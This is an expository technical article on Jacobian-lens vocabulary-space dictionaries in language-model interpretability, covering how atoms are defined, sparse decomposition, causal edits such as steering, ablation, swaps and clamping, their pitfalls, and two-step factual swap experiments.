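# Testing vocabulary-space dictionary atoms by causal intervention

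## Writing an activation as a sum of word directions

Language models are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. While processing text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Training, not a designer, determines what these numbers represent. A vocabulary-space dictionary is one tool for interpreting them. It pairs each entry in the model's vocabulary with a direction in activation space, chosen for its link to the model's output of that entry. Each direction is called an atom, and the vocabulary entry is its label. A researcher can then approximate an activation as a sum of a few atoms and read off their labels.

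Experiments can check such labels. If an atom is labelled *spider*, then strengthening it, removing it or swapping it for the *ant* atom should change the model's behaviour in the way the words suggest. Most such experiments concern one dictionary, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title alludes to a theory of conscious access from neuroscience, but the tests of the dictionary don't depend on that theory.

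### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at layer ℓ as a running total:

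h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the token itself. Attn_k is the contribution of the attention part of layer k, which moves information between positions, and MLP_k is the contribution of the layer's second part, which processes each position separately. In the models discussed here, attention at each position uses information only from that position and earlier ones, so a position can influence only itself and later positions.

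To make a prediction, the model normalizes the vector from the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token w is the inner product of its row, u_w, with the normalized vector, and it grows as the two point in more similar directions. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how to fold the linear part of the normalization into the rows, so that u_w becomes the token's effective readout vector. The rest of the normalization rescales all scores equally.

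At the last layer, each token w already has a labelled direction, the row u_w. The dot product of u_w with the vector gives the score of w, and a small push along u_w raises that score fastest. Comparable directions are harder to find at a middle layer because many layers of nonlinear computation still lie between the vector and the output.

### Three dictionaries

The oldest method, the logit lens of 2020, applies W_U directly to the middle layer, so its atoms are the rows u_w at every depth. This assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The assumption is reasonable near the top of the stack, where the remaining layers add little, but less so further down. Gurnee and colleagues describe a prompt that their main test model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers with *red* through the intermediate step *Mars*. The logit lens shows both words in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's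 depth it returns fragments such as *vah* and *valea*.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer they train an affine map, A_ℓ h + b_ℓ, so that applying the unembedding matrix to the result comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The atoms are the rows of W_U A_ℓ, and the constant b_ℓ is not part of any atom. This training favors any cue that helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. On the Mars prompt the tuned lens shows *red* from 38% of depth onward, with *Mars* lower in the list. Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant term and found that it accounts for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the first third of the layers. Because the constant is the same for every input, the tuned lens at those depths mostly shows what the model tends to output in general.

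The J-lens starts from a causal quantity. Add a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The disturbance passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and at every later position t′. For a small enough δ, the shift is proportional to it:

shift in h_final,t′ ≈ K δ, where K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

K is a Jacobian, a square table of partial derivatives that records how fast each coordinate of the final vector moves with each coordinate of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt and from position to position. The lens matrix J_ℓ is its average:

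J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues computed the average Jacobian J_ℓ over one thousand 128-token sequences of text resembling a model's training data. The J-lens atoms are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. The atom for token w is v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w, where u_w is the token's readout vector at the last layer and J_ℓᵀ maps it back to layer ℓ.

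For any small push δ, the average first-order change in the score of w is the inner product of v_w and δ. The label w on an atom therefore means that, among all small pushes of the same length, the one along v_w raises the score of w the most on average. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* derives this property from the fact that the average of a linear quantity is linear. The atoms also give a way to read an activation, because multiplying it by J_ℓ and then by W_U gives each token a score that equals, up to the normalization, the inner product of the activation with that token's atom.

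The implementation departs from the formula in two small ways. For Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the penultimate layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. The published pseudocode also sums over target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally and all sequences have the same length, this scales the matrix by a constant and does not change the atoms' directions.

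*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) explains why a derivative should do better here than a fitted map. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote it at Anthropic's invitation. In a context about basketball, a regression estimates what the final layer will hold, so it absorbs everything that later layers tend to compute in such contexts. The derivative measures what the model would become more likely to output if the activation held slightly more *basketball*. Nanda argues that this change is too small to engage the later nonlinear processing, so the lens shows only what is already in the activation. That claim is too strong for a single prompt, because a derivative taken on one prompt still includes the linear part of whatever later layers do with the concept there. The case for the J-lens therefore depends on averaging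 the derivative over many prompts.

### What the averaging keeps

Slightly increasing a direction that stands for *hot* might raise the score of *cold* on a prompt that asks for an opposite, *chaud* on one that asks for a French translation, and *hot* itself where the text just continues about the weather. A Jacobian from one prompt captures only the effect on that prompt. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, it mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the use of that concept in the current context. In an average over a thousand prompts, each context-specific use should count for little, while the tendency to produce the word itself remains because it recurs across prompts.

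Averaging over later positions matters for a similar reason. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier work on factual recall found that a model looks up *basketball* at the token "Jordan", well before the word is a plausible continuation. Including later positions in the derivative captures the direction's eventual effect of making *basketball* more likely, which a derivative restricted to the next token would largely leave out.

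How well the averaging does this job is partly a mathematical matter. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the effect of J_ℓ on any direction v of unit length into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the response to a push along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the responses agree in direction. The lag coherence ρ_τ measures this agreement across later positions, and the context coherence ρ_c measures it across contexts. If a push along v moves the output strongly one way in half of all contexts and equally strongly the opposite way in the other half, the responses cancel in the average and ρ_c is zero, however much the model depends on v in each context. The dictionary is therefore biased against directions that the model uses heavily but in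 different ways in different contexts.

Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged. They plotted the singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs, for four open-source language models, and the average Jacobian's values were distinct from those for individual prompts. Their further predictions, about which features the lens ranks first, held in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences, but nobody has yet tested them on a full language model. The identity above, however, is exact for any network, and it means that an atom's label can be right on average while fitting few individual prompts well.

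### From a ranked list to a sparse sum

The simplest way to use a dictionary is to score every atom against an activation and list the top few. Their labels give an impression of the activation's content, but the list is not a decomposition, and a decomposition built from it may not be unique.

A model's vocabulary has more entries than its residual stream has dimensions, so the atoms are more than enough to span the space, and a given activation has many expansions. For example, in a plane with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.6, 0.8) equals the third atom alone, but it also equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Any weighted average of these two expansions works as well, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer one.

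Gurnee and colleagues impose two restrictions. No weight may be negative, and at most k atoms may take part, with k usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can express exactly. Any particular choice of k atoms, with non-negative weights, sweeps out a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. The limit on k does the real work here: without it, and with weights of either sign, practically every vector would qualify, since the atoms typically span the whole residual stream. For a given activation, the nearest point in the J-space is its word part, and the difference between the two is the remainder. (The formal definition in their appendix is slightly looser. It projects onto the full span of the chosen atoms, which permits negative weights, so it agrees with the cones only when the best weights turn out non-negative.)

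The value of k is a convention. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) sets k to 25 in its definition, whereas Gurnee and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary and vary it between experiments.

Trying every set of 25 atoms from a large vocabulary is out of the question, so they use gradient pursuit, an approximate method. In its standard form it builds the sum step by step:

1. Find the atom with the largest inner product with whatever part of the activation the current sum leaves unexplained. At the start, that is the whole activation.
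2. Add this atom to the active set.
3. Move the weights of all active atoms a step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. In the non-negative version, keep them at zero or above.
4. Subtract the new sum from the activation and return to the first step, until k atoms are active.

The method is greedy: it never reconsiders a whole set at once, and nothing guarantees the best possible sum.

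Gradient pursuit can pick quite different atoms from a ranking by inner product, because atoms overlap. In an invented example, let *soccer* be (1, 0, 0), *football* roughly (0.9, 0.44, 0) and *tired* (0, 0, 1), and let the activation be (1, 0, 0.5). The inner products are 1.0 for *soccer*, 0.9 for *football* and 0.5 for *tired*, so the top two are *soccer* and *football*, although *football* ranks high only because it overlaps with *soccer*. Gradient pursuit also picks *soccer* first, but subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0.5), which has no overlap with *football*, so the second pick is *tired*.

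*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) studies how a model's assistant character varies with the language of the conversation. It reads each direction both ways, using gradient pursuit to find a small set of atoms that rebuilds the direction and a ranking to find the tokens at either extreme.

The number of atoms in even a sparse sum can differ from the number of concepts in the activation. Several atoms can represent one broader concept. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark", Gurnee and colleagues found *whale*, *fish*, *submarine* and *ocean* among the top J-lens readouts. Other concepts have no atom, because each label has to be a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, so the lens can show it only as the fragment *black*. Nanda expects the same problem with numbers, because many models give each digit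 its own token but probably have a direction for twenty-two. He regards the atoms as noisy approximations even of the concepts they do name, and expects the noise to cause more problems when researchers intervene with an atom than when they only read it.

### How much of the activation, and at which depths

Gurnee and colleagues count the atoms in an activation by adding them one at a time and comparing each gain in accuracy with the gain from an equally large set of random directions. They need this comparison because a search through so many candidates will always find some that fit by luck. They stop counting when the next J-lens atom improves the fit by less than a random direction would. The median count is around 25 in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero in the first third of the layers.

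With that many atoms, the word part explains at most 10% of the variance of the activations, over and above what the random directions explain. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall internal activity, without mentioning the comparison with random directions. The word part's share before subtracting that baseline must be somewhat higher, but the remainder is still much larger. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary from the activations without reference to the vocabulary, gives some idea of what the remainder contains. Only a small fraction of the learned features aligned with J-lens atoms, and the others were mostly syntactic or bookkeeping features.

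A coordinate of an activation can barely vary and still determine the model's answer, or vary widely without affecting later layers, so its share of the variance doesn't measure its causal role. Ostrow and colleagues prove the general point with a two-dimensional counterexample, in which a direction selected by the averaging can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on the word part.

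Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and number each from 0 to 100 by its percentage of the model's depth. The atoms exist at every layer, but their readouts are coherent only from about 38 to about 92. Below 38, the atoms occupy a small subspace, and the scores are hardly more peaked than noise. At about 38, the atoms spread into more dimensions, the scores become more peaked, and the top word more often stays the same from one position to the next. Above 92, the readouts switch to the token the model is about to produce.

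All of these measures come from the lens. An empty readout at 20% of depth could mean that the model has formed no concept there yet, or that an average Jacobian over so many layers is too crude to find it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and offer one test that does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and measured where the activation fell on the line between the two unblended cases. In early layers, it shifted roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. So something changes in the model at the depth where the readouts become coherent, but this does not show that earlier layers hold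 no concepts that words could name.

The exact boundaries may be particular to the Claude models. Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 prompts. He compared the geometry of the atoms across layers and found a similar but less clean pattern of blocks, with the middle region made of two or three overlapping bands.

### What the label leaves open

In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that lenses and similar reading methods mainly reveal what an observer can decode from an activation, not whether the model uses it. The J-lens partly overcomes this limit because its atoms come from causal effects. But these are the effects of very small pushes on the label's own score, averaged over many contexts. The atom for *France* is named that because a push along it tends to raise the score of *France*. When a prompt asks for a capital city, a model that uses the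 atom well should raise the score of *Paris* instead. A label that describes an atom's average effect on output therefore may not describe what the model does with it.

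## Steering, ablating, swapping and clamping, and what each can show

To find out what a model does with an atom, a researcher edits the activation along the atom's direction and lets the remaining layers run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses four such edits. Depending on the edit, the result is evidence about whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour (sufficiency), whether the behaviour needs it (necessity), or whether some other effect passes through it (mediation).

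### The four edits

Steering adds a multiple of an atom v to the activation h, at one or more layers and token positions:

h ← h + αv

α sets the strength of the intervention. If the model behaves as the label predicts during the intervention, that amount of v was sufficient for the behaviour on that prompt. The model may still produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism without the intervention.

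Ablation removes the atom. A negative α does this roughly, and projecting out v does it exactly:

h ← h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

Here ⟨v, h⟩ is the inner product, which is zero after the edit. Ablation gives evidence about whether the model needs a component. If the answer changes, either the model needed the component or the edit damaged something else. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the component, but this isn't quite conclusive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how intervention tests can go wrong, cites earlier evidence that language models can compensate for removed components.

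A coordinate swap involves two atoms, a source v_s and a target v_t. Let V be the matrix with these two as its columns. The coordinates c are the two weights for which the weighted sum of the atoms comes closest to h, and the pseudoinverse V⁺ computes them. The function σ exchanges the two entries:

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

A swap leaves everything orthogonal to both atoms unchanged. The change it makes equals (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s), so it is steering along the difference between the atoms, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the source concept is barely present, the swap has little effect.

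A successful swap shows that exchanging the two coordinates is enough to redirect the model. This result is more specific than an ablation's, because a swap should produce one particular new answer, which general damage would rarely do. A swap doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the source and how much from adding the target.

Clamping holds chosen coordinates at the values c* that they had, at the same layer and position, in an undisturbed run. In the notation of the swap, with V now containing all the atoms to hold:

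h ← h + V(c* − V⁺h)

Clamping changes nothing on its own, so researchers combine it with another edit. Suppose adding some vector x changes the model's answer, and later layers may be responding to x by writing *spider* into the residual stream. To test whether the *spider* coordinate mediates the effect, the researcher adds x again while clamping that coordinate at every layer and position. If the effect disappears, it went through the coordinate, and if it persists, it took another route.

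The result depends on which atoms the researcher clamps. If the clamp covers only *spider*, the concept can still pass through the atoms for *spiders* or *arachnid*. If it covers 25 atoms, it also blocks other content that lies in their span. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues clamp all the atoms in the concept's word part, plus the atom that names the concept if it is not already among them.

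### What happens when atoms overlap

The overlap between atoms affects each of these edits, as an invented example with three dimensions shows. Take two atoms of length one:

v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and the activation

h = 2v_s + 0.5v_t + (0, 0, 1) = (2.3, 0.4, 1)

The inner products of h with the atoms, which are what the lens reads, are 2.3 for v_s and 1.70 for v_t. On this reading the target looks almost as strong as the source. The coordinates are 2 and 0.5. The pseudoinverse recovers them by correcting for the overlap ⟨v_s, v_t⟩ = 0.6:

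c_s = (2.3 − 0.6 × 1.70) / (1 − 0.6²) = 2
c_t = (1.70 − 0.6 × 2.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.5

Of the target's reading of 1.70, the source atom supplies 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Projecting out v_s gives (0, 0.4, 1) and lowers the reading of v_t from 1.70 to 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 that the target's own share of the activation would give. The projection removes 2.3 units of v_s, although the activation contained only 2. The other 0.3 came from the part of v_t that points along v_s. The activation's coordinates are now −0.3 for the source and 0.5 for the target. Subtracting exactly 2v_s would instead leave (0.3, 0.4, 1), where the source's coordinate is zero but its reading is still 0.3.

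"Removing an atom" can mean setting its reading to zero or setting its coordinate to zero, and these are different interventions whenever atoms overlap. Either one also changes the readings of overlapping atoms. If a model gets worse after a researcher ablates *spider*, part of the decline may come from weakening *insect* or *web*.

The choice of procedure matters more with several atoms. Subtracting both original projections from h removes the shared part twice, giving (−1.02, −0.96, 1) and making both readings strongly negative. Projecting out v_s and then v_t gives (−0.192, 0.144, 1), and the opposite order gives a different vector. Only projecting out the whole plane that the atoms span gives (0, 0, 1).

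The swap handles the overlap better. It exchanges the coordinates 2 and 0.5 and produces

0.5v_s + 2v_t + (0, 0, 1) = (1.7, 1.6, 1)

The readings have also changed places exactly, to 1.70 for the source and 2.30 for the target, because the atoms have the same length. The source still reads 1.70 after a perfect swap, so a lens readout that still shows the old word isn't a sign that the swap failed.

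Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the strength of the swap. In the example, this gives the activation (1.1, 2.8, 1), with coordinates of −1 for the source and 3.5 for the target. The edit no longer exchanges the two coordinates, and the activation now contains a negative amount of the source, which the definition of the J-space excludes.

### The circularity objection

Even a correctly calculated edit can be a poor test, because the J-lens defines its atoms by their effect on the output. The objection runs as follows:

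1. By the definition of v_w, adding αv_w changes the average score of the word w by ⟨v_w, αv_w⟩ = α‖v_w‖², to first order. For any positive α, this is positive.
2. A researcher who steers with v_w and counts how often the model says w is measuring a property that went into the atom's construction.
3. Success in this test is therefore no evidence that the atom represents the concept w, or that the model uses the atom in its own computations.

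Gurnee and colleagues accept much of this. They write that one should expect, "by construction", some relationship between the lens and the model's output.

The first step holds only for small pushes and on average, whereas actual steering uses large pushes on particular prompts. Success is therefore likely but not certain, and a failure would be informative. But making a model output w by adding v_w doesn't distinguish a good atom from a mediocre one, because a much cruder dictionary could also pass. Adding a row of the unembedding matrix to a middle layer also tends to raise the score of that row's word, since the residual stream carries part of the addition to the output.

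The objection also applies to ablation. Projecting out v_w lowers the average score of w whenever its reading is positive, so it is unsurprising if the model stops outputting w. When Gurnee and colleagues ablate the strongest atoms at each position, they leave in place those whose tokens are among the ten most likely outputs of the undisturbed model. The objection applies as well to swapping *soccer* for *rugby* when the prompt asks the model to name the sport it is thinking of.

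Other predictions go beyond the definition, including one about timing. The lens matrix averages over all later positions, so it does not specify at which of them a word should appear. Gurnee and colleagues added the *lightning* atom to the user's part of a conversation that asked the model whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model named lightning at the point in its answer where the report belonged, and not before. This is better evidence than plain steering, but a small boost to *lightning* at every position might also make the model say the word only where a noun fits. Checking the word's rank at the other positions, even where the model says something else, can test this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues used those positions as a control.

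Another prediction is about answers that depend on a concept the model never states. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the *spider* atom with the *ant* atom should change the answer from 8 to 6. The definition of the *ant* atom involves the score of *ant* but not the score of *6*, and the model names neither animal.

One loophole remains. To first order, the swap changes the average score of *6* by

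(c_spider − c_ant) × ⟨v_6, v_ant − v_spider⟩

If the *ant* atom overlaps with the *6* atom more than the *spider* atom does, swapping *spider* for *ant* pushes the model towards answering 6 directly, without any step that looks up how many legs an ant has. Gurnee and colleagues test for this by comparing the layers in which swaps take effect. The *ant* swap should take effect in the same layers as a swap of *8* for *6* if it works through this overlap, and in earlier layers if the model still has to compute the answer from the concept. Another check is to substitute the same number for two different intermediate results in a calculation. If later layers compute with the number, the final answer should depend on which result it replaced, whereas a fixed overlap between the number's atom and one answer's atom would favour that answer both times.

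### Edits beyond the range of a first-order approximation

Passing these tests does not show that the edited model works as the unedited one does. The definition of a J-lens atom covers only very small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as an averaged first-order operator and points out that the approximation is usable over a smaller range where the network's response curves sharply. Beyond that range, the atom's definition no longer determines what the edit does.

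Normalization adds to the problem. Most current models rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, so a very large addition shrinks everything else. In the earlier example, the third entry of the normalized vector is 0.39. Adding 10v_t gives (8.3, 8.4, 1) before normalization, and the third normalized entry falls to 0.08 even though the edit didn't change that entry directly. A model that stops answering properly under this much steering may do so only because the rest of its activation has become too small to use.

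Yan and colleagues also compare the average Jacobian with the best linear fit over all the activations that the model produces. A theorem by Stein implies that the two are equal if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution:

average of K = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here K is the Jacobian, f is the function from an activation h to the final vector, and the right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary regression. The equality assumes that the final vector depends on a single activation. In a transformer, it also depends on the activations at other positions, which are correlated with h. The regression slope therefore includes part of their influence, whereas the derivative holds them fixed. Nanda's argument that a derivative should do better than a fitted map rests on this difference, so the equality does not undercut it.

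Yan and colleagues then separate two sources of error. The first is curvature that no linear map can reproduce, and the second is the gap between the average Jacobian and the best linear fit, which appears when activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, both errors grow with a layer's distance from the output, which is a reason to trust interventions in early layers less. But Yan and colleagues measured the errors on the model's natural activations, so their results don't establish a safe value of α for steering.

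Yan and colleagues' analysis also helps in choosing where to intervene. They define the Jacobian energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of the derivative from the earlier position to the later one. A small fraction of pairs carries most of the energy. Many of these pairs connect a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. When they built the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions by energy, it recovered intermediate concepts better. The same push can therefore have a strong effect at one position and almost none at another, so if steering at a single token fails, the cause may be the choice of token rather than the atom.

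### Pathways that are silent in normal runs

A moderate edit can also succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as the researcher hypothesized. Patching along a direction means replacing the coordinate along that direction in one run with the value from another run.

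*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examines the toy network at the centre of the dispute. The network copies an input x to its output through three hidden units, whose activations are x, 0 and x. The output is the sum of these activations, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

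A run with x = 1 has hidden units (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the value from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first unit, but the patch splits the difference equally between the first and second units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By this test, the patched direction controls the output perfectly, although it leaves out the third unit, the only one that carries the signal in normal runs.

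Makelov and colleagues called such results illusions and proposed a way to detect them. They split a direction into a part that the next layer's weights map to zero and the remainder. If patching along the remainder alone has much less effect than patching along the whole direction, they suspect an illusion.

Wu and colleagues reply that this criterion also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the right direction, but only its component (0, 0.4, 0.2) affects the output. Patching along that component alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the criterion would classify the correct direction as an illusion. They argue more generally that activations can vary along a direction when only part of it affects later computation, and that this is not a flaw in the representation.

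Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In one experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences in which two named people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and one of them hands something to the other. It gave the recipient's name correctly 91.6% of the time. Patching along the trained directions in its MLP layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. That gap can halve without changing the model's answer, for instance when the higher probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

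Wu and colleagues show that the criterion is too broad. Their example doesn't make the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 a faithful account of the network, because the patch sets the second unit to 2, which no input does. But the correct patch produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. An activation outside the model's normal range is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to discredit a result.

### Parasite features

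Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem that can arise without inert units. Suppose one direction separates the inputs by some property, and another, causally unrelated direction steers the output. A trained mapping can link the two, so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second. They call the result a parasite feature. It is harder to spot than the disconnected and dormant units of the toy network because both directions can be active in ordinary runs.

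A network can provably pass the test for an algorithm it doesn't implement. There is always an invertible linear map under which it passes if the two groups of inputs are compact and far apart along the separating direction, compared with the distance that activations have to travel along the steering direction. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for pure rotations.

In one experiment, researchers trained a mapping on Pythia-1b, a small language model, for an absurd grammar rule that the model does not follow, namely that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Patching the value from one sentence into another then changed the verb to match the rule.

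Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and researchers had proposed that it tracks whether the ones digits produce a carry. Sutter and colleagues found a feature that seemed to control this. For the prompt 27 + 64, patching in "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they projected out the two-dimensional subspace that the mapping had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random subspaces. The feature was therefore sufficient to control the sum, but the model hardly needed it for addition. The same separating direction could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10.

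J-lens atoms have some protection against this. Nobody trains them to make a particular swap succeed, so the dictionary cannot adapt to the hypothesis under test. Their definition also keeps a completely disconnected direction, like the one in the toy example, from contributing to a reading along a single atom. If a direction a never influences any output, its inner product with the atom v_w is zero, so a reading along v_w cannot come from a.

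A derivative measures what would happen if the activation moved in some direction, whether or not it ever does. An atom can therefore include a dormant component, one along which the activation never moves in practice, and steering or swapping may work mainly through that component. Ablation helps check for this, because removing something that was always absent has no effect. The evidence for an atom is much stronger when adding it produces the predicted behaviour and projecting it out impairs the same behaviour.

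### Controls for a fair comparison

Any large enough disturbance will change a model's output, so a result means little without comparison edits that match the original in size, layer and position. Gurnee and colleagues rescale their edits to the same magnitude when they compare the parts of a concept vector. Otherwise, a long vector could seem more important than a short one simply because it moves the activation further. In some ablation experiments, they also match each control's size to the ablation's at every layer and position.

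A random direction of the same length is the simplest control, but a lenient one. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens atoms as to random directions. A random vector may therefore have little effect because the model barely responds to it, so finding that an atom has a larger effect doesn't show that its label is right. For one set of ablations, they also used stricter controls of equal size, which weaken the activation along directions taken from the model's own activations on unrelated text or from sparse autoencoders.

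The atom of an unrelated word tests the label more directly. Both are J-lens atoms, so if *carpet* changes the number of legs as readily as *ant* does, the effect does not depend on the word's meaning. A word from the same category is a closer match, and it tests whether the effect depends on the specific concept or only on its general type. Replacing *France* with *China* should give the capital of China, and replacing it with *Egypt* should give that of Egypt. If both swaps instead give an unrelated capital, the edit has only disrupted the model's knowledge of France. Choosing the replacement at random from the category keeps researchers from picking pairs that happen to work. When the task is to name the swapped word itself, Gurnee and colleagues also exclude replacements that were already among the model's ten most likely answers.

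The same-category control matters most when the measured behaviour starts close to zero. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a sentence hints at a country and the model has to name a different one. The model almost never names the forbidden country, so nearly any damage can only raise that error rate. The researchers therefore compare ablating the forbidden country's atom with an equally large edit that suppresses another country's atom. The difference between the two error rates is the part of the effect specific to the forbidden country.

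## Swapping a concept the model never states

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must work out that the animal is a spider, then recall how many legs spiders have. The word *spider* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues found it in the J-lens readout of Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When they swapped the coordinates of the *spider* and *ant* atoms at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

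The reading alone would not have shown that the model uses *spider*. The model could have learned a direct link between spinning webs and the number eight, in which case later layers could produce the answer without using the animal's name. The swap changes the activation only within the plane of the two atoms and leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model's other information about webs and spinning still indicates a spider. The model nevertheless answered for an ant, so on this prompt the two coordinates were enough to determine which animal's legs it reported.

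### An earlier test with the logit lens

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a similar test with logit-lens directions two years before the J-lens appeared. They asked two open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, questions such as which country is home to the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The intermediate is association football and the answer is England. They applied the logit lens at the last token. In LLaMA-2-7B, the intermediate peaked at an earlier layer than the answer, averaged over the questions.

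They then tried to delete the intermediate. Let z = W_U h be the logit-lens scores of an activation h, and let z* be the same list with the intermediate's tokens lowered to the smallest score in the vocabulary. The edit moves the activation towards one that has the scores z*:

h ← h + W_U⁺(z* − z)

The vocabulary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so usually no activation has exactly these scores. The pseudoinverse W_U⁺ gives the activation whose scores are closest, but this also shifts the scores of other words somewhat.

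In layers 15 to 20 of both models, this edit lowered the probability of the final answer. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely lowered it at any layer. Another experiment, which didn't involve a lens, found an effect at a similar depth. Li and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the output of one attention or MLP component with its output when the model was given only the second step, such as a question about the home country of association football. Replacing the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most.

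These results make it likely that the models use the intermediate, but a random token is a lenient control, and a swap is a harder test. If the directions for *France* and *Paris* overlap, deleting *France* could lower the probability of *Paris* even if the model never uses the country to find its capital.

### Fifty two-step questions

Gurnee and colleagues applied the coordinate swap to 50 two-step factual prompts with known intermediates. For each prompt, they chose a random replacement from the same category as the true intermediate, so they replaced an animal only with another animal. They counted a trial as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's most likely next token. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

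If each prompt supplied one trial, these rates correspond to 27 and 35 successes out of 50. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the advantage of the larger models is uncertain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the successes themselves. A disrupted model might produce the right leg count for an animal by luck, since only a few counts are common, but it is much less likely to produce the right capital city that way. A trial may fail because the swap was too weak, the atom fitted the concept poorly, or the model reached its answer without the intermediate.

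In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. Their prompts have the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the intermediate is *Texas*. For cities outside the United States, the intermediate is the country. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 American ones and 30 of the 51 others. At the token for the American city, the state was among the J-lens's top five words from a median of layer 7 onward.

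They edited the activation at that one token, in one layer at a time, with a simpler formula than the coordinate swap:

h ← h − r v_s + 4|r| v_t, where r = ⟨v_s, h⟩

Here v_s and v_t are the unit-length atoms of the old and new states, and r is the old state's reading. The edit sets that reading to zero, up to the overlap between the atoms, and adds four times as much of the new state.

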